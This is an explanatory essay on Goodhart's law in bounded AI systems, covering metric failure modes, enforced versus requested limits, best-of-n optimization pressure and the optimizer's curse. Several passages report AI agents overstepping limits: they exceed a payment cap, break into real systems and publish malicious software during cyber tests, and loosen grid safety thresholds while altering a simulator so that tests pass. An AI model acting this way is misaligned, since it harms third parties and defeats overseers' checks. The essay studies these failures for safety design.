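# Which Goodhart effects a narrow task prevents: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial failure in bounded AI systems

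## Four ways an optimized metric fails, and what makes a task narrow

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people use it as a target. If a school rewards its teachers for test scores, the scores may go up without the pupils knowing any more. The problem can arise wherever a number stands in for something harder to measure, and AI systems work largely by raising or lowering such numbers. Training a spam filter lowers its error rate on labeled mail, and training a chatbot raises a score that predicts which answers people will like. In both cases, the number only approximates what the designers want.

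The goal, G, is what the designer wants, and usually nobody can measure it when choosing. The metric, M, is the measurable stand-in that the system optimizes; many authors call it the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe a system whose possible states each have a true worth G(s) and a score M(s). A "regulator", their word for whoever does the optimizing, cannot see G, so it sets a threshold c and allows only the states where M(s) is at least c. Raising c puts more optimization pressure on the metric, as does comparing more candidates before choosing one. A Goodhart effect occurs when this pressure weakens or destroys the relation between M and G.

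The name comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who told a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975 that a statistical pattern is likely to break down when the authorities lean on it "for control purposes" (published as *Problems of Monetary Management*, 1984). Central banks had begun to guide policy by measures of the money supply. Goodhart recalls in an account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the measures they chose as targets broke down worst, and he calls his remark a "humorous, throwaway line".

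### The four effects

In *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), Scott Garrabrant proposed that Goodhart's law covers at least four different mechanisms, and illustrated each with basketball. His later paper with David Manheim gave simple models of them.

The regressional effect comes from noise. In the model, the metric M equals the goal G plus normally distributed noise. A candidate with a very high M probably has both a high G and a large error in its favor, so on average its G falls short of its M. Height helps in basketball, but the best player when Garrabrant wrote was only 6′3″, and a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably not play as well. This happens without any change in the population. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that the effect is unavoidable because every inexact metric has it. It is also the most benign of the four, since the candidate with the highest score still has the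 highest expected G, even though that expectation is lower than the score suggests.

The extremal effect begins when the search goes beyond the range in which anyone observed the relation between metric and goal. The model changes at a threshold a: G = M + x while M is at or below a, and G = M + y above it. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, stood 8′11″ because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk, so a line relating height to basketball ability, fitted to ordinary players, would have badly overrated him. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. In the first, the true relation is the same everywhere but the designer's model of it is too simple. For example, someone may fit a low-degree polynomial because the higher terms hardly show in the data, and optimization then leads to the region where those terms matter. In the second, the relation itself changes.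 A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds what the gauge was built for, which changes the relation between measured wind and damage.

Garrabrant gives an example that distinguishes this from mere noise. Many cases are plotted by metric and goal, and the two rise together, but no case can exist outside a large circle around the average. If we draw a few cases at random and keep the one with the highest metric, it will tend to be good on the goal too. If we draw enough of them, the one we keep will be at the far edge of the circle along the metric axis, where the goal is back at its average. Without the circle, further draws would have kept improving the goal.

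The causal effect can arise when a high metric value comes from changing a case rather than selecting among existing ones. In the shared-cause model, the metric M and the goal G each scatter around a common cause X. Selecting cases with a high M mostly selects cases with a high X, and so with a high G, but raising M by a route that does not pass through X leaves G unchanged. Garrabrant's example is a person who wants to be taller, notices that height and basketball skill are correlated, and starts practicing basketball. (Height is the goal here and skill the metric, the reverse of the other examples.) One can recognize the effect because it disappears when one samples a case with a high metric value instead of making the value high. Manheim and Garrabrant use causal diagrams to distinguish three such interventions.

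The adversarial effect requires a second agent that has a different goal and knows the metric is in use. For example, aspiring professionals might lie about their height. Manheim and Garrabrant model a less obvious case that involves no falsification. The regulator's metric is the regulator's goal plus another quantity, X. The agent selects first, for high values of its own goal multiplied by X. Suppose the agent's goal and X are each negative as often as positive. Their product is high when both are high or both are very negative, so this selection keeps as many states the agent dislikes as states it wants, and gains the agent nothing by itself. The regulator then selects for a high metric, which favors a high X. This removes the states the agent disliked and keeps the ones it wanted, so the regulator's selection serves the agent's goal.

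These effects often occur together. An adversary can cause damage by exploiting noise, pushing the system into an extreme region or intervening on the causes.

### Objections, and a rival scheme

The four-way split is still in use. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites it alongside newer formal work on reward hacking, in which an AI system raises its score without doing the job. The split has also drawn objections, the most direct in an online reply, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*.

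The critic argues that the regressional effect isn't Goodhart's law, because the relationship between metric and goal doesn't collapse. Suppose height correlates imperfectly with skill, and taller players are better on average, even among the very tall. Height was then a decent but imperfect guide before anyone recruited by it, and it is no worse a guide among the very tall. The critic allows one technical exception, that the correlation coefficient usually shrinks within a selected group. If metric and goal are both normal and correlate at 0.8 over all candidates, they correlate at only about 0.38 within the top one percent by metric. The slope of the line relating goal to metric is unchanged, but the metric varies so little within this group that noise accounts for most of the variation in the goal.

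The critic is probably right about the history. Goodhart's account focuses on people who change their behavior once an authority sets a target, and Garrabrant's post identifies the adversarial effect as the main mechanism behind the original law. Manheim and Garrabrant also concede in a footnote that their categories do not match the original discussion. This matters less to a designer, because the shortfall from noise is real whatever it is called, and a designer who ignores it will expect too much of the system.

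A second complaint in the same reply is that "adversarial" covers too much. It groups together a job applicant who lies, a company that inflates its reported earnings and a trained agent that finds a loophole in its reward. The critic has since come to think the category is worth having but should be divided. One candidate for a separate category is a reward whose maximum is in the right place but whose slope misleads the agent as it learns. For example, one agent learned to walk out of bounds immediately because ending the episode with zero reward was better than continuing and risking penalties.

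*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) makes such a division, into accidental steering, coordination failure, adversarial misalignment, input spoofing and filtering, and goal co-option. Accidental steering requires no ill will. Several agents each push a shared system by an amount too small to cross the threshold a, but their pushes add up to more than a, and optimizing the metric then works against all of them. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) instead separates an agent that shifts effort toward whatever a fixed evaluation measures from one that spends some of its effort making its output harder to evaluate. The paper proves its results about the first kind of agent, but its results about the second are conjectures. Together, the two papers answer the complaint fairly well, though they make the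 list of failures longer.

The critic also points out that the regressional and extremal effects have statistical definitions while the adversarial one is defined in terms of agents, which makes it very hard to show that the categories exclude one another or cover everything. The critic now thinks this classification may be the best anyone can do. The categories do overlap. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studies reward models, which are networks that learn to predict which of two answers a person will prefer, and uses answer length to illustrate two different effects. If longer answers really were better throughout the training data, and stop being better only at some length beyond it, then answers past that length are an extremal failure. If longer answers were better only because informative answers tend to be long, then padding an answer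 is a causal failure. An engineer cannot tell from an overlong reply which failure occurred, and the remedies differ. A cap on length deals with the extremal failure, but padding an answer that stays under the cap would still raise its score.

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) discuss a case that is harder to classify, in which an agent seizes control of the signal that indicates what its makers value. They consider calling it extremal, causal, or a fifth type, but do not decide. Usage of the labels also varies between papers. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) describes the regressional effect as a correlation that breaks at the optimum, which is closer to the original definition of the extremal effect.

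*Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, an essay by Mateusz from the group Convergence Analysis, offers a rival scheme that treats every Goodhart problem as a mistake about cause and effect. The optimizer may be wrong about structure (which variables influence which), function (the shape of an influence), or randomness (how chance is distributed, for instance when someone assumes that severe accidents are rarer than they are). Each mistake can arise because the optimizer learned wrongly, because the world changed after the learning, or because the optimizer's own action made an otherwise accurate model wrong. Combining the three mistakes with the three causes gives nine categories, and Garrabrant's four effects fit into them. In this scheme, causal failure is a mistake about structure, and extremal failure is a special case of a mistake about function. Regressional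 failure involves a direct path from the intervention to the metric that bypasses the goal, and adversarial failure is one way in which the world at the time of action can differ from the world at the time of learning.

This classification is tidier as theory and resolves the complaint about mixed definitions, but it hides a distinction that matters to a reviewer. It counts both a hostile seller and a change of season as a changed world, though only the seller will respond to what the reviewer does next. The older list separates the two, and each entry gives the reviewer something different to check: the size of the error in the metric, the range of cases in the data, how an action raises the score, and who would gain from a false score. Overlap does little harm in a list used this way, since the reviewer still finds a weakness that falls under two headings.

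Gao and colleagues optimized against a metric and used a gold reward model, a large scoring model, to stand in for the true goal. The gold score first rose and then fell. Under simple assumptions about the noise, a purely regressional effect cannot produce a fall, because the goal keeps rising with the metric, only more slowly. They therefore judged the extremal effect the most likely cause.

### Measuring how hard a metric is pushed

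According to Demski and Garrabrant, as optimization grows stronger, the effects tend to appear in roughly this order: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. To use this ordering, a designer needs some measure of optimization strength.

The easiest method to measure is best-of-n. The system produces n candidates independently, the metric scores each one, and the system keeps the highest. Researchers use the KL divergence to measure how far this moves the system from where it started. If p(y) is the probability of an output y before optimization and q(y) is its probability afterwards, the KL divergence is the average of log(q(y)/p(y)) over the outputs of the optimized system. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Zero nats means the output probabilities haven't changed. A system that discards the worse half of its outputs and otherwise behaves as before has moved log 2 nats, or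 about 0.69.

For best-of-n a short calculation gives the figure. Rank all possible outputs by score, so that each sits at some percentile u between 0 and 1. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere on that scale. The best of n draws lands below u only if all n of them do, which has probability uⁿ, so outputs at percentile u have become n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as they were. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the new distribution gives

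KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 100, this is 4.61 − 0.99, or about 3.6 nats. For n = 10,000, it is 9.21 − 1.00, or about 8.2 nats. Using a hundred times as many candidates therefore adds only 4.6 nats. The largest run by Gao and colleagues used 60,000 candidates and came to about 10 nats.

The calculation assumes that no two candidates tie. Many papers state the formula as an equality, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a system with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Drawing more candidates can at most make the system give the better output every time, so the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when n² times the probability of the likeliest output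 is far below 1, which makes the same output unlikely to come up twice among the n candidates. Long texts normally meet this condition, but a component that answers yes or no does not, and the formula's value for it at n = 100 is about five times too high.

Distances in nats also compare poorly between methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which changes the system itself in many small steps, uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain. Some changes to a system's output add to the distance without affecting the score. The measure gives clean trends within one method, but a limit of, say, 6 nats tested for best-of-n is little guide to the right limit for a model trained with reinforcement learning.

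### Four things that "narrow" can mean

Unlike optimization pressure, which has a formula, "narrow" has several meanings that people seldom separate. LessWrong's glossary entry *AI Services CAIS* defines an AI service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, with bounded resources and in bounded time. The term comes from Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which argues at length for building advanced AI out of such services. The definition combines several limits, and four of them need separate treatment because a designer can set each independently.

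A task may have a narrow aim, such as putting the correct postal code on each envelope rather than improving the mail in general. It may have a narrow range of inputs, such as printed envelopes from one country and never handwritten ones. It may permit few actions, such as choosing among twelve sorting bins. It may also come with limited time and resources, which cap how long the system runs, how much computation it uses and how many candidates it can compare (the n in best-of-n).

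Drexler points out that bounding a system's task does not require bounding its knowledge of the world. For example, a language model trained on a large part of the internet can be used solely for work on postal codes.

Suppose a company uses a coding agent and a mail filter. Most people would call both systems narrow, but they are narrow in nearly opposite ways. The coding agent's only job is to reduce the number of seconds a slow test suite takes to run, and its only input is one repository. But it can run any command the machine accepts, including one that deletes the slow tests, and it has all night to try ten thousand variants. The mail filter can only deliver a message or set it aside, and it has a few milliseconds to decide, but its input is whatever any stranger chooses to write.

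## Writing down the task, its metric and its limits

A designer who calls a system narrow may mean that its aim, inputs, actions or resources are limited, and a reviewer cannot check a limit that nobody has written down. The first step is therefore to write a short statement of the goal, the metric, the parts of the goal that the metric omits, and each limit along with what enforces it.

Drexler describes ordinary engineering objectives under similar headings: purpose, scope of action, allocated resources and permissible side effects. The scope of driving software, for example, is particular cars, usually on particular streets. He also argues that a system can stay on its task without a formal definition of it. Developers of translation systems don't formally define translation, because the training data, scoring function and computing budget define the task implicitly. That is a fair point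 about building such systems, and the written statement of the task can be in plain language. But reviewers still need that statement, because without it they have nothing to compare the metric with.

### A statement for one service

Take the coding agent whose only job is to speed up a slow test suite, a collection of small programs that check whether a larger program still works. The goal is for developers to learn sooner whether a change has broken their program. The metric is the suite's median running time, in seconds, over five runs on one reference machine. It doesn't measure whether the suite still catches faults, whether it also runs faster on other machines, or whether people can still read its code. The repository includes packages from outside the company, so strangers wrote some of what the agent reads.

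The limits might look like this:

| Limit | What makes it hold | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The agent changes only configuration and setup files | Its account has no write access to anything else | Enforced |
| Every test still runs | A separate program, which the agent cannot edit, counts the tests and rejects a change if any is missing | Enforced |
| The suite still catches faults | The same program plants 50 known faults and rejects a change if the suite misses one it used to catch | Enforced for those 50 |
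| The agent contacts no other machine | Its machine has no network connection, and a trial connection must fail before each session | Enforced |
| The agent tries at most 200 changes in two hours | A scheduler ends the session | Enforced |
| The speed-up carries over to other machines | A sentence in the instructions | Requested |
| The setup code stays readable | A sentence in the instructions | Requested |

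Filling in the middle column exposes gaps. The first limit doesn't fully protect the tests, because a configuration file can still skip the slow ones, so someone has to count the tests that run. Counting isn't enough either, because setup code can replace a real database with a dummy that always returns the expected answer. All the tests would then run quickly, but some would check nothing, which the planted faults are meant to catch. The last two rows show where to expect trouble, since the agent can raise its score by tuning the suite to the reference machine and the only safeguard is a written instruction. The designer could fix this by changing the metric to time the suite on several machines.

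### Requested limits and enforced limits

An enforced limit holds whatever the system outputs, because something outside the system blocks the action, whereas a requested limit holds only if the system complies. With today's language models, the two are easy to confuse because a designer can type "never spend more than $40" in a few seconds and it reads like a rule.

An experiment in *EAIR* (2026) tested almost exactly that rule. Several AI agents dealt with a simulated customer who contacted a company five times in one quarter. An agent could approve a payment of up to $20 alone, and the quarter's payments had a cap of $40. The total exceeded the cap in 48 of 60 runs. In 47 of these, several agents had made payments that were each within the rules. Such violations occurred in 21 of 30 runs under mild pressure to meet performance targets and in 26 of 30 under strong pressure. The extra payments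 did not improve results by the company's own measure, as the success rate on service targets was 7.3 percent in both conditions. Agents with access to the shared cap did not always apply it to the next payment. A payment system that kept a running total and refused any payment beyond $40 would have kept every run within the cap.

The agents in that experiment may have lost track of the total. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) concerns agents that understand a constraint and break it because doing so improves a performance metric. No adversary is present, and the instructions do not ask for the violation. Clearer wording would help little in such cases, because the agent already understands the rule.

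A designer can also believe a limit is in place when it is not. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test had the narrow aim of retrieving a hidden piece of information from a fictional target machine. All four prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems the exercise covered.

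The models never departed from the narrow goals of their exercises, but they could take actions across the internet. One recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because the test network could reach it and its name matched the fictional target's. Another published malicious software in a public repository while repeatedly reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and 15 outside systems installed the software.

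Anthropic believes the incidents would not have occurred if the isolation had worked as intended. It also judges that the models behaved badly by explaining away evidence that they were on the real internet and pursuing the task recklessly. Stating a scope might have helped in one case, the run against the similarly named company. When researchers replayed parts of that run with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead considerably less often. The model that published the malicious software was harder to deter, and stopped only when researchers gave it unambiguous evidence that the internet was real.

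Anyone who believes that a machine is isolated has little reason to list the outside systems that are off limits, so a single error in the isolation can leave no limit in place. The trial connection in the table guards against this. Repeating each enforced limit in the instructions is also worthwhile, because doing so takes almost no effort and the instruction sometimes works when the barrier fails.

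### Drexler's argument from cost

Limits on actions restrict what a system can do with its abilities. Drexler argues that narrowness can also restrict the abilities themselves, and that in that case stronger optimization makes a system safer. He compares such systems to vehicles, where a race car cannot carry a load of passengers and a bus will never set a land speed record. An efficient translation system will never plan a vehicle's path, because that ability would take up capacity and computation without improving its translations.

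The argument can be put in a formula. Suppose that developers look for the system with the highest value of

V = M − aR − cE,

where M is the metric for the task, R is the amount of resources the system uses, E is the size of its unintended effects on things people care about, and a and c set how heavily the developers charge for each. An off-task ability increases R and does nothing for M, so it lowers V, and a thorough search for the highest V will exclude it. The same applies to elaborate and harmful plans, since planning takes information and computation too. Drexler points out that a need not match the real price of computing. Developers can set it higher in order to shape the system.

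The argument has two conditions. First, the objective must be bounded in space, time and scope, so that remote or long-term effects add nothing to V and optimization does not favor them. Second, the value function must penalize both resource use and unintended effects, so a and c must be above zero. Drexler considers these "natural conditions for AI services".

The penalty for unintended effects is the difficult part, because someone has to measure E with another metric, which will have its own errors and omissions. Drexler suggests using models that predict what people would approve or disapprove of, but these can also fail under optimization.

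A penalty on resource use favors ways of improving the metric that use few resources, whether or not they serve the goal. Suppose the test suite takes 600 seconds. An hour of careful work cuts that to 400, while a configuration line that skips the slow tests takes a minute to write and cuts it to 60. The shortcut has the better M and the lower R, and raising the weight a increases its advantage. Only an E that counts the skipped tests, or an enforced limit, rules it out.

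This makes the argument's effect on causal failure mixed, because it discourages elaborate routes to a high score that bypass the goal but encourages simple ones. It helps more clearly against extremal failure, since a bounded objective does not reward the system for pushing the wider world into unfamiliar states, though the search can still reach strange cases inside the task. It helps against adversarial failure only where the system itself is the adversary, because a system with no spare capacity for modeling its overseers is badly placed to deceive them. Making a mail filter more efficient, for example, does not make the spammers who write to it any less capable. The argument does nothing about regressional failure, because the noise in M remains and a harder search for high values of M picks up more of it.

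### General models in narrow jobs

Drexler's argument is about systems that developers optimize for one task, but most narrow services today are not built that way. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) observe in *On the creation of narrow AI* that the most competent AI systems in any domain are general, and that developers who want a specialized model typically start from a general model and train it further. A coding assistant built this way can still do things unrelated to coding, such as answer questions about Roman history or home cooking.

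Their experiments suggest why this may be hard to avoid. They trained small networks on the artificial task of deciding whether the number of ones at certain positions in a string of bits is odd or even. Four easy versions each involved four positions, and a hard version involved all sixteen. When the training data contained both the easy and the hard versions, 27 of 40 networks learned the hard one within two billion examples, but none of the 40 did when it contained only the hard version. One explanation is that networks learn the four small answers first and then combine them. If real skills depend on one another like this, a developer who wants only one narrow skill may still have to train on many. The researchers call the task fairly contrived and note that self-driving cars do not need training on a broad collection of text, so the result won't apply everywhere.

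They also tried to narrow broad networks after training. They trained networks on two separate families of these tasks, then removed the neurons that contributed least to one family. A little further training often brought back some ability on the other family as well, because the two had become entangled. The degree of entanglement varied a good deal between networks. When they first trained the network with a penalty that pushes whole groups of weights to zero, they could remove more neurons, and the unwanted ability did not come back.

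That penalty applies to resource use, much as Drexler describes, and it had the effect he predicts. His mechanism seems sound where developers apply it. A company that gives a general model a narrow prompt does not apply it, and neither the prompt nor the company's wish for a narrow product removes the model's other abilities. The cost of computing probably does not create enough pressure to remove them, because one general model can serve many applications and that breadth is useful to its seller.

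A second argument of Drexler's is stronger for such models. He notes that a system cannot perform a task that requires information it lacks, and that restricting resources and information at a system's boundary constrains it even if its inner workings are opaque. Much of that information can no longer be withheld from a general model, because the model saw it in training, but restrictions on actions still work. A model that can only output one of twelve bin numbers cannot send an email, however much it knows about email. For most current services, then, the safety of a narrow task depends much more on enforced limits than on missing abilities.

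### What happens to attributes the metric omits

The statement lists what the metric omits because optimization can damage whatever is left out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes, all of which a person values. Resources are limited, so beyond some point raising one attribute means lowering another. The system receives a metric that depends on only some of the attributes. If the system settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the system could still raise its score by lowering an omitted attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise one that the metric includes.

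Their example is a service that recommends content. The designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four may add up to at most 100. The metric contains only ad revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, that the site starts with high diversity and well-being, and that the attributes move in equal pairs:

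| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Metric | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 7.0 | 1.0 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimization helps at first because the site had neglected revenue and engagement. After the second row it does harm, and gaining the last 0.14 points on the metric lowers total value by almost two points. As in Garrabrant's circle example, the goal's value falls at the far edge. This is mainly an extremal failure, although the designers could have foreseen it by asking what the metric left out.

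The central theorem gives two conditions under which such losses have no limit. The first is that, for any level of total value, the achievable states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. If both hold, fully optimizing any incomplete metric that rises with each of its attributes brings total value below any chosen level, whichever optimization algorithm is used.

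A narrow task can keep the second condition from holding by enforcing a minimum for an omitted attribute. If the site could not let diversity or well-being fall below 4, optimizing the same metric would stop with revenue and engagement at about 5.8 each and a total of 19.7, which is better than the start. An instruction to care only about revenue and engagement sets no such minimum. It causes the loss, and it is safe only when something else protects the remaining attributes. In the coding agent's task statement, the test count and the planted faults provide that protection.

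Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyze a stricter version in which the system leaves all omitted attributes exactly as they were. If the metric also weights the included attributes as the person does, every gain in the metric is an equal gain in value. But in the example, the site starts with all its resources in use, so freezing diversity and well-being at 6.4 leaves no room for improvement. Attributes that nobody has thought of are also hard to freeze, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge.

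Their other remedy is to keep changing the metric. At each step the designer includes the attributes that give the most value for the resources they use. In the example these are the lowest ones, so the designer starts with revenue and engagement and stops when all four attributes reach 5. The guarantee holds only if the system does not waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often the designer steps in. A system that wastes resources might destroy a lot of diversity for a little revenue, and in the worst case the designer's best option is to switch it off immediately. A written statement should therefore include a date for its next revision and an enforced limit on how much the system can change the world before then.

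### How much information a safe objective must carry

A designer could try to write a better metric instead of protecting the omitted attributes. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate how much information about the goal a metric would need to contain for a very capable system to optimize it safely. They consider metrics that score only outcomes and ignore how the system achieved them. In their example, a coding agent maintains an electricity grid's software and is scored on the number of outages and on passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer can patch either fault after noticing it, but nobody can list all the possible faults in advance.

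They compare two kinds of ignorance. A robot whose control network has random settings will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a random objective might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. The expected value of the goal in the first case can be far higher than in the second, and they call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold t set between the two. Theorem 1 states that, to reach at least t on average, the metric must satisfy

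I(G; M) ≥ (1/p) × D(t ‖ b),

where I(G; M) is the information that the metric carries about the goal, in bits. The baseline b is the expected value from maximizing the best random objective, plus half a standard deviation. D is the KL divergence between two coin flips that come up heads with probabilities t and b:

D(t ‖ b) = t log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b)).

The remaining quantity, p, is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the probability that a capable system trying to bring it about would succeed, averaged over the environments the system might be in.

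With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01, the first term of D is 0.5 × log₂ 50, or 2.82, and the second is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99), or −0.49, so D is about 2.3 bits. The metric must carry about 5 bits of information about the goal if p is 0.5, and about 2.3 billion bits if p is one in a billion. A person who picks the better of two answers supplies at most one bit, so in the second case the designer would need at least 2.3 billion such judgments.

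Attainability has so much influence because describing one safe outcome doesn't help much if the system can't reach it. The designer therefore needs to list alternatives. If each is attainable with probability p, the system will go through about 1/p of them before it finds one it can reach. Marklund and colleagues suggest that a single outcome for their coding agent, meaning a full record of future requests, data and logs, might take terabytes to specify, and that the list might need millions or billions of entries.

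The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent and follow the same distribution, so learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. It also assumes that the goal is independent of which outcomes are attainable. These are strong assumptions, and neither fits an electricity grid well. Two possible years of operation that differ only in one line of a log are equally good, and engineers design grids so that good outcomes are easy to reach.

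A second theorem relaxes the first assumption by grouping outcomes of equal value, so that p becomes the attainability of a group. The researchers argue that this changes little, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. In the extreme case, where all the outcomes in a group are attainable under the same conditions, the group is no more attainable than one of its members. This is the weakest step in the argument, because a description like "the grid stays up all year" covers an enormous number of detailed histories, and a competent operator can nearly always reach one of them. If people's values depend mostly on broad descriptions like this, the bound shrinks to a few bits.

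Marklund and colleagues are concerned with highly capable agents in complex environments, so applying their bound to narrow tasks is an inference from the formula. Enforced limits on actions should shrink the bound in two ways. First, a mail filter can only deliver a message or set it aside, and it can do either at will, so p is 1. Second, the baseline rises, because a filter that maximizes a random objective does nothing worse than misfile mail. Raising the baseline from 0.01 to 0.4 lowers D from 2.3 bits to about 0.03.

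The answer depends on what counts as an outcome. If an outcome is the complete record of a year's mail, including every word that strangers wrote, p is tiny again even though the filter can do no more than before. The bound stays small only if the value of the year is roughly the sum of the values of single decisions, which is reasonable for mail but less so for a system whose early actions change its later options. The bound is also only a minimum, so a metric that meets it may still be bad. For example, a filter could satisfy the formula and still set aside every job offer.

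The paper's last theorem concerns limited capability, and its authors call it Goldilocks' Law. It starts from the best policies available to a system that knows nothing about the goal or the environment, and penalizes the system for moving away from them. The system chooses the probabilities P of its policies to maximize

λ × (expected metric) − KL(P ‖ P₀),

where P₀ spreads its probability evenly over those starting policies and λ is the optimization pressure. Suppose there is some chance that the starting policies differ in how well they serve the goal. Then however few bits the designer can convey, some metric within that budget and some λ above zero give a better result than the starting policies do. A crude metric can therefore be worth optimizing a little, even when optimizing it fully would be catastrophic. For the coding agent, this supports giving the cap of 200 candidate changes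 a place among the enforced limits. But the theorem proves only that a suitable metric and a suitable pressure exist, so the number 200 has to come from measurement.

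## Estimating how much of a high score is noise

When the coding agent times 200 changes to the test suite and keeps the fastest, part of the measured saving is luck, because run times vary even when the suite doesn't change. Enforced limits don't prevent this, since the agent has broken no rule. But a designer can estimate how much of the saving is luck, which makes the regressional effect the easiest of the four to correct.

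### The expected goal at a given score

Suppose that the goal G has a normal distribution among the candidates, with mean μ, and that the metric M is G plus independent normal noise with mean zero. The share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between candidates is

w = Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise)).

To find the expected goal at a given score, consider the quantity G − wM. Its covariance with M is Var(G) − w(Var(G) + Var(noise)), which is zero by the definition of w. For jointly normal variables, zero covariance means independence, so knowing M doesn't change the expected value of G − wM, which is μ − wμ. Adding wM back gives

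E[G | M] = μ + w(M − μ).

On average, only the fraction w of a candidate's excess score is real. Suppose the best of 100 candidates is selected, with μ = 0, Var(G) = 1 and a noise variance of 1. The scores then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 3.55. Here w is 1/2, so the winner's true value is about 1.77 on average.

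| Noise variance | w | Winner's average score | Winner's average worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 2.80 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.55 | 1.77 |

The noisiest metric produces the highest top score but selects a worse candidate than the other metrics do, so a designer can't compare two metrics by their top scores.

Adding candidates increases both the real gain and the overstatement. With a noise variance of 1, going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises the winner's average score from 3.55 to 5.45 and its average worth from 1.77 to 2.72. This steady rise in worth depends on the normal distribution and can fail if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are much more common than in a normal distribution.

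### When the highest score is still the right choice

The expected goal rises with the score whenever w is above zero, so the highest of several equally noisy scores is still the best choice, as *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, likewise attributes the problem to the estimate, not the decision. The inflated estimate causes problems later, when someone uses it to set a budget, make a promise to customers or decide whether the project was worth its cost.

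The rule can fail when some scores are noisier than others. A reader's comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay posted by lukeprog, gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labeled 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels contain large random errors, and the highest label is 60. Suppose the chooser knew that boxes hold about 45 coins on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The errors have a variance of about 66, so w for the noisy labels is 25/(25 + 66), or 0.27. The label of 60 then shrinks to an expected 49 coins, and the box labeled 50 is the better choice.

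*Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) cites a real example of this effect. Among the 50 top-scoring schools in Pennsylvania, six came from the smallest 3 percent of schools, about four times their share. A small school's average is noisier because it depends on fewer pupils, so small schools are overrepresented at both the top and bottom of such rankings. An AI system that compares the raw scores of a candidate tested on 20 cases and one tested on 2,000 will also mistake noise for quality. It should test both on the same number of cases, or shrink each score by its own ratio before comparing them.

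The rule also doesn't show that the top candidate is better than no change. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studied language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, scored them on a small set of test questions, and kept the best one if it beat the current version. After the first round, only 4 to 39 percent of the rewrites were real improvements, depending on the setting, and on average they did harm.

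When the real gain G from a change has a negative mean μ, the formula gives a positive expected gain only if the measured gain exceeds −μ × Var(noise)/Var(G). Suppose rewrites lower accuracy by 4 points on average, their real effects have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the noise has a standard deviation of 8 points, which is realistic for a test of 16 questions. The threshold is 4 × 64/16, or 16 points. A rewrite with a measured gain of 10 points has an expected real gain of −1.2 points, even if it is the best of the four.

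### The optimizer's curse and its correction

In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler coined the term "optimizer's curse" for the disappointment that follows from choosing the option with the highest of several noisy estimates. Their simplest illustration, which the wiki entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes, has three options that are all worth zero. Each estimate is correct on average and has a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so someone who believes it will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. With 30 options, the average disappointment is about 2.

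Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, but more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, traced the wrong figures to an error in their simulation. When the true values are two standard deviations apart, the chooser picks the best option 92 percent of the time but still overestimates the chosen option's value by 0.21 on average, not the 0.05 first reported. Reliably picking the best option therefore doesn't show that its score is accurate.

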